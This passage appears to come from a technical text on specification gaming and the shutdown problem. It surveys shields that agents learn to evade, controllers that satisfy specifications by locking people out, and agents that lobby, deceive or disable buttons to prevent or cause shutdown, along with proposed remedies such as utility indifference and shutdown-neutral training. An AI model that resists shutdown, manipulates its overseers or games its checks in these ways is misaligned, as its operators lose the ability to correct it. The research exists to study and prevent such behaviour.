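The researchers also tried a penalty without blocking. In Pong, they made it larger than the total reward the agent could get in a game, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. This removed the incentive, but the agent never stopped causing catastrophes, probably because it kept forgetting to avoid them. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it seldom experienced the penalty, and further training gradually erased what it had learned. When the researchers switched off learning and had the agent always take its preferred action, it stopped attempting catastrophes.

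A learned shield needs many examples of the event it should prevent. For Pong, the person spent about 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about 4 hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting that many would take 110 days if the agent attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations.

In the warehouse, a shield that blocks the command to disable the bumper sensor would restore the solution in which the robot actually limits its collisions. This works only if the designer anticipates that command and the robot has no other way to interfere with the sensor, such as wedging something behind it.

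Shields can also create a new event to avoid. Saunders and colleagues penalised the agent for each blocked action, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a later method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward whenever a human starts to intervene. A robot can earn more under this rule by driving well enough that nobody needs to step in, or by making mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to take over, with a human as backup, so the robot's incentive would then depend partly on what that second agent fails to notice.

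### Ending the exposure

The simplest way to avoid collisions is not to drive. Suppose parking returns 0 and is perfectly safe. Under the limit of 0.05, the robot has no reason to park, because driving can return 87.5. Under a limit of 0.01, the best honest policy drives carefully on half the trips and parks on the rest, for an average return of 40. With a penalty, parking is better than careful driving once λ is above 4,000, since 80 − 0.02λ is then negative.

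In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that found a more unusual solution. It learned to play Nintendo games from a short recording of his play, by finding numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up. It then tried many sequences of button presses and chose those that raised these numbers most.

The program stacked its Tetris pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

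The program had no explicit rule against losing. Pausing scored better than the other futures it tried. Murphy's account of Bubble Bobble, another game where the program paused when its situation looked bad, suggests why. He thought pausing probably registered as modest progress because a counter for the music kept rising. The program resumed that game after about a thousand frames, when its search found a good move, but in Tetris there was probably no good move left to find.

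Road Runner shows the opposite incentive. In this Atari game, a bird collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. Reinforcement learning agents often learn to let the coyote catch them at the right moment on Level 1, because dying then lets them replay part of the level. They score more this way than on Level 2, which takes them a long time to master.

Saunders and colleagues treated any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe and trained a Blocker to prevent it. An early version worked until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote there. The Blocker apparently did not classify this as dangerous because the scene looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no Blocker.

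The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without a shield. The agent kept trying variations, without any plan to deceive the Blocker, and dying still increased its reward whenever the Blocker failed to prevent it.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

The Tetris program avoided ending a game and the Road Runner agent sought to lose a life, but both chose the option that led to a higher score. For an agent that can shut itself down, the choice depends on how much reward it expects from continuing and how much its designer assigns to having stopped.

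In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study this question for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent takes no actions and receives no observations or rewards. They prove that, for such an agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

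If rewards are never negative and some available action leads to a positive total, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, because that action is worth 0. If all rewards are negative, staying alive is always worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

Moving the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best if all policies run for the same number of steps, because their totals all fall by the same amount. But an agent that can stop early also controls how many times the 1 is subtracted. Martin and colleagues point out that a designer can avoid the reversal by modelling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

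The same issue arises with the instruction "no collisions". Suppose a robot works for up to 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a collision at each step. A collision ends the run, and no further reward follows. The robot can also switch itself off before it starts. Without discounting, three reasonable ways to score it give these expected totals:

| Scoring rule | Keep working | Switch off at once |
|---|---|---|
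| −1 for a collision, 0 otherwise | −0.63 | 0 |
| +1 for each working step without a collision | 62.8 | 0 |
| +1 for each step without a collision, working or switched off | 62.8 | 100 |

Each rule favours fewer collisions while the robot is working, and only the second also favours staying on. The third also has positive rewards, but the robot keeps receiving them after it switches off, so they give it no reason to stay on.

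Benchmark designers use the same principle. Several walking tasks in CRAX give a constant bonus for each step the robot stays upright, and a fall ends the episode. The task with hazards along a path also penalizes falling. Without these terms, a robot whose expected penalties exceeded its expected rewards could score higher by falling early.

The theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate, and no real computer could run the most general agents in the paper. Martin and colleagues also show that an agent that has to learn about its environment may misjudge the danger. AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts out considering every computable environment, becomes increasingly sure that what it is doing won't kill it, even if the risk remains, because it has only ever experienced surviving. Such an agent could have a strong incentive to stay alive and still take large risks.

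The paper tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. It acknowledges that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. For example, a robot trying to end its run might drive off a loading dock.

An adjustable penalty can change the sign of the reward during training. Suppose an unskilled robot earns 50 per trip but collides half the time. With a multiplier of 250, its average score is 50 − 125 = −75, while a robot that refuses to start scores 0. If refusing is easy to discover, the robot may learn to stay parked before it learns to drive well enough to score 75.

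## A controller that meets its specification by blocking others

A limit on expected cost still allows some trips to end in a collision. Engineers who need a guarantee for every possible run can use reactive synthesis, in which a program builds a controller from a logical specification. Any controller the program finds provably meets the specification whatever its environment does. The environment is everything outside the controller, including other people. The controller may meet its specification by getting in those people's way, even though it doesn't learn and has no reward to maximise.

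### Safety and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property that a program can have. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction precise by treating each run of a program as an endless sequence of states. If a run violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property has no such point, because every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property.

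"The alarm must not sound" is a safety property, since the goal fails the moment the alarm sounds. "No request may go unanswered" is also phrased as a negative, but it is a liveness property, because it requires that every request eventually get an answer. A request that has waited an hour may still be answered, so no observation can prove that the goal has failed. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes the goal a safety property.

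### The locked door

Suppose a service robot staffs the reception desk of an office and must leave no request unanswered. It can hand over an answer only while somebody is at the desk, though anyone may collect it. If visitors stayed away for ever, the robot could never deliver anything, so the engineer adds the assumption that visitors keep reaching the desk. The specification is then

GF v → G(r → F a)

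where v means that a visitor is at the desk, r that somebody makes a request, and a that the robot answers all waiting requests. G means "at every moment" and F means "now or later", so GF v means that visitors reach the desk again and again without end.

Many specifications for synthesis require the system to keep its guarantee if the environment behaves as assumed. This implication is false only when the assumption holds and the guarantee is broken, so a controller can make it true either by keeping the guarantee or by making the assumption false. Suppose the robot also controls the lock on the front door, and visitors can't open it themselves.

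| What happens | Visitors keep reaching the desk? | Every request gets an answer? | Specification true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot serves everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot ignores a request while visitors keep coming | Yes | No | No |
| Visitors stop coming while a request is waiting | No | No | Yes |
| The robot locks the door for good after the first request | No | No | Yes |
| The robot locks the door for good before anyone arrives | No | Yes, as there are none | Yes |

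The engineer added the assumption to excuse the robot when visitors stay away by choice. But the formula is true no matter who makes the assumption false, so it also excuses a robot that locks visitors out. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

Serving visitors and locking the door satisfy the specification equally well, so it gives the robot no incentive to choose one over the other. The choice depends on incidental features of the synthesis program, and a slight preference for simple controllers could be enough to favour locking. If visitors might ask for something the robot can't supply, locking the door becomes the only way to guarantee that the specification is met, so the robot has an incentive to do it. This incentive to control other people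 comes from the specification's logical form alone and doesn't require learning or a drive for self-preservation.

### Why a deadline is not enough

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Many tools therefore use a restricted form called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. Its assumptions and guarantees consist of starting conditions, safety rules, and events that must happen again and again.

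GR(1) tools also read the implication more strictly, requiring the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must grant every request in the next step. The assumptions are that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment can't satisfy both assumptions, so the plain implication holds. Under the strict reading, the system fails because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before any assumption has failed. If the grant only has to come eventually, there is no step at which the system has broken its guarantee, so it can again meet the specification by withholding grants.

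A ten-minute deadline would similarly stop the service robot from locking the door while a request is waiting, but not from locking it before anyone arrives, because then the deadline never starts.

A similar problem occurs in model checking, in which a program tests whether an existing design has a given property. Engineers say a property is vacuously satisfied when it holds only because its trigger never occurs. For example, "every request gets an answer" is true of a design in which nobody can make a request. Vacuous satisfaction often reveals a mistake, although *Temporal antecedent failure* notes that engineers don't regard every such case as a problem. A model checker can only detect vacuous satisfaction, but a synthesis program generates the design itself, so it can produce one in which the trigger never occurs.

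*Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* extends vacuity checking to specifications that have no design yet. This check may not detect the locked door, because the same specification also permits a robot that leaves the door open and answers real requests.

### A maze and a forklift

Existing tools produce controllers of this kind. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a robot in a maze three cells wide and two cells high. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It shares the maze with a second robot, which they call the obstacle and which they assume keeps visiting the other two corners. Walls force both robots to use the middle column to change rows, but they can easily take turns.

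The synthesis tool slugs produced a different solution. Once the obstacle had moved to the upper row, the robot went to the lower left corner and stayed there forever. If the obstacle didn't move immediately, the robot parked in the middle column instead. In both cases the obstacle could no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption failed and the robot no longer had to visit its own.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, ran into this problem with a physical robot that had to keep delivering cargo. They assumed that driving forward would eventually take the forklift away from a station, and that its station sensor wouldn't change while it stood still. In some cases the forklift drove forward, was still at the station one step later, and stopped forever. It could then never leave, which made the first assumption false. This controller blocked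 nobody else, so the loophole also covers assumptions about a robot's own movement.

Maoz and Ringert found the cause by tracing each move of an 80-state controller back to the specification. Their final controllers had about 3,000 states, too many to inspect by hand. In a second paper, *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications and found that this kind of loophole was common.

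### Requiring that the assumption stays possible

The engineer can't simply demand that both the assumption and the guarantee hold, because visitors may stay away whatever the robot does. Majumdar and colleagues instead require the controller to be non-conflicting. After every finite history that can occur under the controller, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils all its liveness assumptions. If L is the set of endless runs possible under the controller, A the set of runs that fulfil those assumptions, and pfx(X) the set of finite beginnings of runs in X, the requirement is

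pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A)

A robot meets this requirement if it locks the door every evening and unlocks it every morning, but not if it locks the door permanently.

No extra clause in the specification can express the requirement, because it isn't a property of single runs. Suppose one robot always leaves the door open, while another locks it for good as soon as somebody approaches. If nobody ever approaches, their runs are identical, and the robots differ only in what would have happened if somebody had.

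The standard algorithm computes the set of states from which the controller can succeed. In the simplest case, with one assumption and one guarantee, it accepts a state for any of three reasons:

- The state fulfils the guarantee, and the controller can carry on successfully from there.
- The controller can force a step that brings it closer to fulfilling the guarantee.
- The state doesn't fulfil the assumption, and the controller can keep the run among such states.

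The third reason lets the robot wait while visitors stay away, but it also lets the robot keep them away. Majumdar and colleagues add the condition that some possible move, by either side, must lead towards the guarantee. The robot may wait if its door is open, since a visitor could walk in and collect an answer. If the door is locked, the move that leads towards a delivery is the robot's to make, so it has to unlock the door.

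This condition isn't sufficient if the robot can keep its guarantee while the assumption fails, as it does when it locks the door before anyone arrives. Adding the assumption to the robot's goals fixes this. Under the implication, the robot still meets its specification if visitors could come but don't.

Both algorithms repeat their calculations until the set of accepted states stops changing. The standard one nests three such loops and the new one nests four. The number of symbolic steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once, still grows at most in proportion to n² × a × g, for n states, a assumptions and g guarantees. This is the same worst-case growth as for the standard algorithm, but Majumdar and colleagues' tests show a practical cost:

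| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard controller | Non-conflicting controller |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Every standard controller in the table blocks the obstacle. Much of the size difference is probably because parking in the way is simpler than taking turns. The researchers made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot and move two cells at a time. The standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze then needed 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting one. The new algorithm was still slower, taking 163 seconds against the standard algorithm's 37.

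### Other remedies

Engineers can also check for the loophole before they build anything. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses an established test that replaces the controller's guarantees with an impossible goal. If synthesis still succeeds, the controller can succeed only by breaking the assumptions. The paper's software for robots, including a quadcopter, reports this as a warning. It also checks each finished controller, because some controllers that met their specifications entered cycles from which they could never reach the designer's goal.

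Another option is to use only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the controller does, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls ensurable. In the office, this could mean giving every visitor a key. For cases where the engineer can't change the assumptions, *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesise controllers that don't prevent any assumption from coming true, even when they could.

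Under the standard implication, one broken assumption also releases the controller from all its guarantees. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can meet this specification without cleaning by standing beside a door so that it never opens. Even if the robot never blocks a door, a single door that stays shut excuses it from cleaning any room.

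Building a single controller that fixes both weaknesses can take time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. Krishna and colleagues avoid this by preparing a separate non-blocking controller for each set of doors that might keep opening. The robot estimates from experience which doors keep opening, and increasingly uses the matching controller. In their benchmarks, it settled on the right one within a few hundred steps. Their proof assumes that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it blocks none of them. That assumption fails if people avoid a room because the robot is there.

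### What the proof leaves out

A non-conflicting controller only has to keep it possible for the assumption to hold. A robot that unlocks the door for only one minute, at three every morning, meets this requirement because visitors could come every night at that time. The engineer can rule out this behavior by specifying opening hours, but only if they anticipate it.

Another limit is that the proof, like a shield, protects only against kinds of blocking that the designer included in the model. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they assume the robot's environment is "maximally flexible." If the obstacle had to return to the lower left corner to recharge before going to the upper right, their non-conflicting robot would block its way, because the model doesn't include batteries. The service robot might likewise wait in a corridor that is empty in the model and block a visitor in a wheelchair.

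An incomplete model can make a controller fail even when the controller isn't exploiting anything. In one of Maoz and Ringert's trials, the forklift's sensor falsely detected a station, so the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The specification assumed that the reading couldn't change while the forklift stood still, but the next reading showed no station, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping. Maoz and Ringert point to a method that lets a controller tolerate a fixed number of violations of its assumptions.

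## An agent that prefers its shutdown button not to be pressed

The reception robot could meet its specification by locking out the visitors who made requests. A request that a machine stop matters more than most, and researchers usually model it as a shutdown button. The event is a press, the observers are the people who can press the button, and the underlying harm is whatever fault in the agent would make them want to press it.

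An agent can keep its shutdown button from being pressed by working well, but also by disabling the button, deceiving the people around it, or making them too dependent on it to switch it off. Carey and Everitt point out in *Human Control* (2023) that even an agent that obeys every shutdown request can use the last method.

Most research on this problem concerns agents that have some other task, which a press would only interrupt. An agent whose goal is for the button not to be pressed is a special case, and its incentives differ in ways that affect how to interpret the experiments.

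### What a press is worth

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which and takes a second action, which may be to shut down. If the button is not pressed, the agent's score is the value of its work. If it is pressed, the agent scores s for shutting down and less for carrying on. An agent that sees the button pressed therefore always shuts down, but a problem arises in the first step.

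Let the default first action have value v and lead to a press with probability p. A manipulative action costs c, so its value is v − c, but it lowers the probability of a press by d. The expected scores are:

- default: (1 − p)v + ps
- manipulative: (1 − p + d)(v − c) + (p − d)s

Subtracting the default score from the manipulative one leaves d(v − c − s) − (1 − p)c. The manipulative action therefore scores better whenever

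s < v − c − (1 − p)c/d

Theorem 1 in *Corrigibility* shows that, for any such action, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if it values shutdown little enough. By Theorem 2, it will accept a loss to cause a press if it values shutdown highly enough.

Suppose the default action has value 10 and gives a 0.5 probability that the button is pressed. Two manipulative actions each have value 9. One lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, and the other raises it to 0.9.

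| First action | Score if shutdown is worth 5 | Score if shutdown is worth 9 | Score if shutdown is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Prevent the press | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Cause the press | 5.4 | 9.0 | 11.7 |

The agent gains by preventing the press if shutdown is worth less than 7.75, and by causing it if shutdown is worth more than 10.25. An agent that wants the button pressed but can't reach it might do deliberate damage until the programmers press it.

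Between the two thresholds, the agent leaves the button alone. That range shrinks as manipulative actions subtract less from the agent's utility. If each one subtracts 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. The designer could stay within this range by making shutdown worth exactly 10, but the right figure changes as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery, which makes its work worth far more than shutdown and gives it a reason to prevent the press.

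Soares and colleagues reject another obvious remedy, which is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. They argue that the agent would still gain from influencing the programmers, so the penalty would only make it look for methods that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover. Osei's penalties for the cleaning robot had the same weakness.

### When nothing else counts

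If the agent instead scores 1 when nobody ever presses the button and 0 otherwise, its expected score is 1 minus the probability of a press. Of the same three actions, the default has an expected score of 0.5, prevention 0.9 and causing a press 0.1. Prevention would still score 0.9 if the agent had to give up all its useful work, because the work no longer counts towards the score. Having to give something up can deter this agent only if the loss would make it less able to prevent a press later.

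This agent does not value running for its own sake. If it switched itself off by some other route and nobody then pressed the button, it would get the maximum score of 1. It also has no reason to disobey once somebody has pressed the button, because it has already scored 0 and nothing it does can change that. An agent with a task has roughly the opposite incentives, as the table shows for one whose designer put no value on shutdown.

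| | Agent with an unfinished task | Agent that scores only the absence of a press |
|---|---|---|
| What it would pay to prevent a press | At most the work it expects to lose | Anything |
| Reason to keep running after a press | Yes | None |
| Reason to switch off by another route | None | Yes, if this makes a press less likely |

### Three theorems with weaker assumptions

*Corrigibility* models an agent that maximises an expected score. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves similar results for a wider class of agents, using conditions on their preferences between possible futures. Thornley calls an uncertain future a lottery.

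| Condition | Theorems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | 1, 2, 3 | The preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer |
| Transitivity | 1, 2, 3 | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Backward Induction | 1 | The agent predicts what it will choose at the next step and uses the prediction now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | 1 | Having tampered with the button makes a future neither better nor worse in itself |
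| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | 1 | Moving probability between equally good lotteries changes nothing |
| Better Chances | 1 | If A is better than B, a higher chance of A in place of B is better, and vice versa |
| Completeness | 2, 3 | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly as good as each other |
| Pareto Indifference | 3 | Two runs are equally good if they achieve the same at every step and any press comes at the same time |
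| Minimal Patience | 3 | In at least one case, the agent accepts a little less now for enough later, and refuses a little more now if it costs too much later |

The First Theorem applies when the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The proof relies on Better Chances, because for an agent that prefers no press, prevention shifts probability from the worse future to the better one. An agent that scores only the absence of a press has this preference by definition, so the First Theorem is enough to show that it will try to prevent a press.

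The Second Theorem shows that other agents also care whether the button is pressed. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, with 0 to 5 discoveries, and between runs of the same length it prefers the one with more. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. By Completeness, it must find them equally good. It therefore prefers a long run with 3 facts to that short run, and the short run to a long run with 1. This means each short run can tie with at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to want the button pressed or to want it left alone.

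According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent that has a preference about whether its button is pressed will accept a loss today to get the outcome it prefers. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today to find three more tomorrow, so it prefers finding 5 and then 6 to finding 6 and then 3. Suppose it also prefers finding 6 and then 3 to finding 6 and then shutting down. By Transitivity, it prefers 5 and then 6 to 6 and then shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to keep the button from being pressed. If it prefers shutdown instead, a similar argument shows that it will accept a loss today to get the button pressed. The more patient the agent, the larger the loss it will accept. This is a problem because an agent with no patience at all would be of little use.

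Any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of these conditions. Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a condition to drop, but reports that on a first look he found none that a useful agent could clearly do without and whose loss would clearly help.

### A factory that lobbies

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. A petrol car earns 2 until the public presses a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The button press could represent a law that bans petrol cars. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, the public presses the button at the end of step 6.

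The agent switched to making electric cars as soon as the button was pressed, but it lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect. Each step of lobbying meant making one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2, while each step of delay gained 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. When one lobbying step could delay the press by 0.2 steps, the agent lobbied once and gained a step. When one lobbying step could delay it by 1.5 steps or more, the press never came during the factory's life. At 5 steps of delay, the agent only had to lobby about one step in five.

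Holtman also varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5, for an earlier one at 2.5, and not at all at exactly 2. These are the two thresholds from *Corrigibility* in a different setting, with the same problem that somebody has to choose the 2 in advance. If the public chose the figure at the time of the press, the agent could lobby over that choice too.

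The simulated agent had an exact model of its world and found the best plan by checking every possible one, so its behaviour is evidence about incentives but not about what a trained system would learn.

### Compensating the agent for a press

Stuart Armstrong proposed letting the agent calculate the balancing figure itself. The method is called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a press brings the agent a bonus that depends on its first action a:

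f(a) = E[value of the work if nobody presses, given a] − E[value of shutdown if somebody presses, given a]

The bonus makes up for the lost work and cancels whatever the agent expected to gain or lose from shutting down. With the bonus, the default action in the earlier example is worth 10 whether or not the button is pressed, and both manipulative actions are worth 9. The agent chooses the default whatever value the designer put on shutdown, and it will never give up any work to change the probability of a press.

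The agent also won't sacrifice any work to keep the button effective. For example, an agent that writes the software for its own cranes on a building site won't spend an extra minute making them halt when the button is pressed. This is true even if shutdown would be a disaster with the cranes still moving, because the bonus grows by as much as shutdown gets worse.

The other flaw is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose the work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 if it only watches the coin. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the value of the work given no press is 10. The bonus gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing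 the news.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a variant that treats the probability of a press as fixed at 25%, whatever the agent does. This variant fails in a similar way. The agent can buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and it will then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Holtman built a form of compensation into the factory agent, and the lobbying stopped. But the agent now planned as if the button would never be pressed. It upgraded the petrol line one step before the press and never used the upgrade. It also would not give up even one car to protect the electric line, which it would need after the press. Holtman fixed this second fault by adding a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could no longer do a minimum of useful work after a press.

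The agent still had a reason to disable the button if doing so raised that step's output by 1%, because indifference removes only the incentives that come from the press itself. Holtman recommends making interference physically difficult. For example, a control centre could send signed messages that permit the agent to continue, with silence counting as a press. The agent also had no reason to avoid building an unstoppable sub-agent that made only petrol engines, since the reward counted whole cars. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually have other reasons to keep control of their sub-agents.

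With that assumption, Holtman argues that the design meets all the requirements in *Corrigibility* across a large class of worlds. Carey and Everitt conclude that no method so far meets them all. The disagreement seems to come partly from how much each is willing to assume about sub-agents. Carey and Everitt consider a later variant, causal indifference, an improvement. It scores the agent as if someone outside had set the button's state, so the agent prepares for both possibilities and has a reason to keep its sub-agents stoppable. The agent still has no reason to make sure the person at the button is well informed.

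None of this works for an agent whose score depends only on whether the button is pressed. It scores 1 if the button isn't pressed, and compensation would raise its score after a press to 1 as well. Every action would then be equally good, so the agent would have no goal.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took a different approach in 2016, which Arbital summarises. They asked whether an agent that learns by trial and error would learn to avoid interruptions that force it to do nothing for a few steps.

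Whether an agent learns to avoid being shut down depends on how it updates its estimates of future reward. Suppose a robot's short route passes an operator who stops it half the time. The route is worth 10 without a stop and 0 with one, and a detour past nobody is worth 8. An algorithm called Sarsa learns from the actions the robot takes, including forced ones, so it comes to value the short route at about 5 and chooses the detour. Q-learning estimates each situation's value from the best action available there. It still values the short route at 10, because a forced stop doesn't change what the robot could have done. A designer can make Sarsa behave the same way by treating interrupted steps as though the robot had acted freely.

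This removes the incentive to avoid the operator without any bonus or balancing figure. But Orseau and Armstrong assumed an agent that can't modify itself, and their result gives it no reason to keep the button working. The protection also requires that the agent lose nothing from a press except opportunities. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward at every press, a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid presses as it would any other penalty.

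### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents with the opposite preference. Their only final goal is to be shut down, and obstacles keep them from reaching it too soon. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and the agent's owners open the safe once it has done enough work for them. If the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off before it uses that skill on anything else, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

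The goal of shutting down also has a natural end, because an agent that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure it has succeeded. An agent that must make a thousand paperclips can always recount them or make a few spares, since it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent seeking shutdown can hardly be mistaken about whether it has succeeded, because any agent that can wonder about this is still running.

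Theorem 2 raises the obvious objection that an agent that wants its button pressed may frighten or annoy people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson regard this as a fault in the obstacles, but a safe failure, because the machine ends up switched off and its owners can try again. They suggest a slow shutdown that first cuts the agent's computing power so far that it can't continue to misbehave, which would make misbehaviour less attractive than work. This is plausible for an agent that produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, but less reassuring for one whose first threat does serious harm. They leave open whether adequate obstacles are possible for a superintelligent agent.

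Training could also produce a slightly different goal. An agent rewarded for pressing the button may come to value the press rather than the shutdown. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent that does want shutdown may resist attempts to give it another goal, because the change would make it less likely to shut down.

### No preference between long and short runs

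Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up Completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long. But it would have no preference between any short run and any long one, so it would no longer have the 30 or more preferences that the Second Theorem implies.

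Having no preference in this sense differs from finding two things equally good. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally will choose the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music may still be unable to rank them if the law career pays slightly more. An agent that lacks a preference between long and short runs in this way won't give anything up to make a long run more likely, even if the long run improves a little.

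Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tried to train such agents. The agents collected coins in gridworlds where stepping on a button made the run longer. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its probability over the possible run lengths, calculated as −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

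Thorstad objects that an agent can meet this definition of usefulness and still collect fewer coins than it could. Suppose a short run allows 1 coin and a long run allows 100. An agent that is equally likely to choose either run, and collects every coin available in it, gets a perfect score for usefulness but averages 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would extend every run and collect 100. Thorstad compares this to someone who argues that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying tax. That person ignores how paying tax affects their chance of jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how it affects the length of the run.

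According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. A defender could add that the loss of usefulness is partly intended. The designer wants people to decide how long the agent runs, and training should remove the agent's tendency to extend its own run whenever this brings in more coins. A neutral agent can still do its best within whatever length people choose. Thorstad's objection is strongest where nobody is available to decide and the agent has to keep itself running to be of any use, as a remote probe might.

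### Whether a request changes the agent's mind

Thorstad also questions how much the First Theorem supports arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people would be unable to switch it off. He observes that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but prefers to drop it when told to. The theorem describes what an agent would choose if nobody had asked it to stop. A request could change that choice in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about harm may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also think it worse to block the button after a request than before one, which violates Thornley's condition of indifference to manipulation.

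The idea that a request is evidence comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to serve a person's values without knowing exactly what they are. If the person is rational, their decision to switch the agent off is evidence about those values. Carey and Everitt warn that such an agent may ignore instructions if it starts with wrong beliefs about the person's values or if the person is less than fully rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even when the person is rational and shares the agent's interests exactly, the agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown simply because each may not see everything relevant. An agent that knows something the person doesn't may rightly expect to serve their shared interests better by continuing to run.

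Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but doubted that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still heed an emphatic warning about a catastrophe. Both points seem right. Thorstad shows that the theorem alone doesn't establish that dangerous agents would refuse to stop, but nobody can yet guarantee that they would agree, as Thornley shows.

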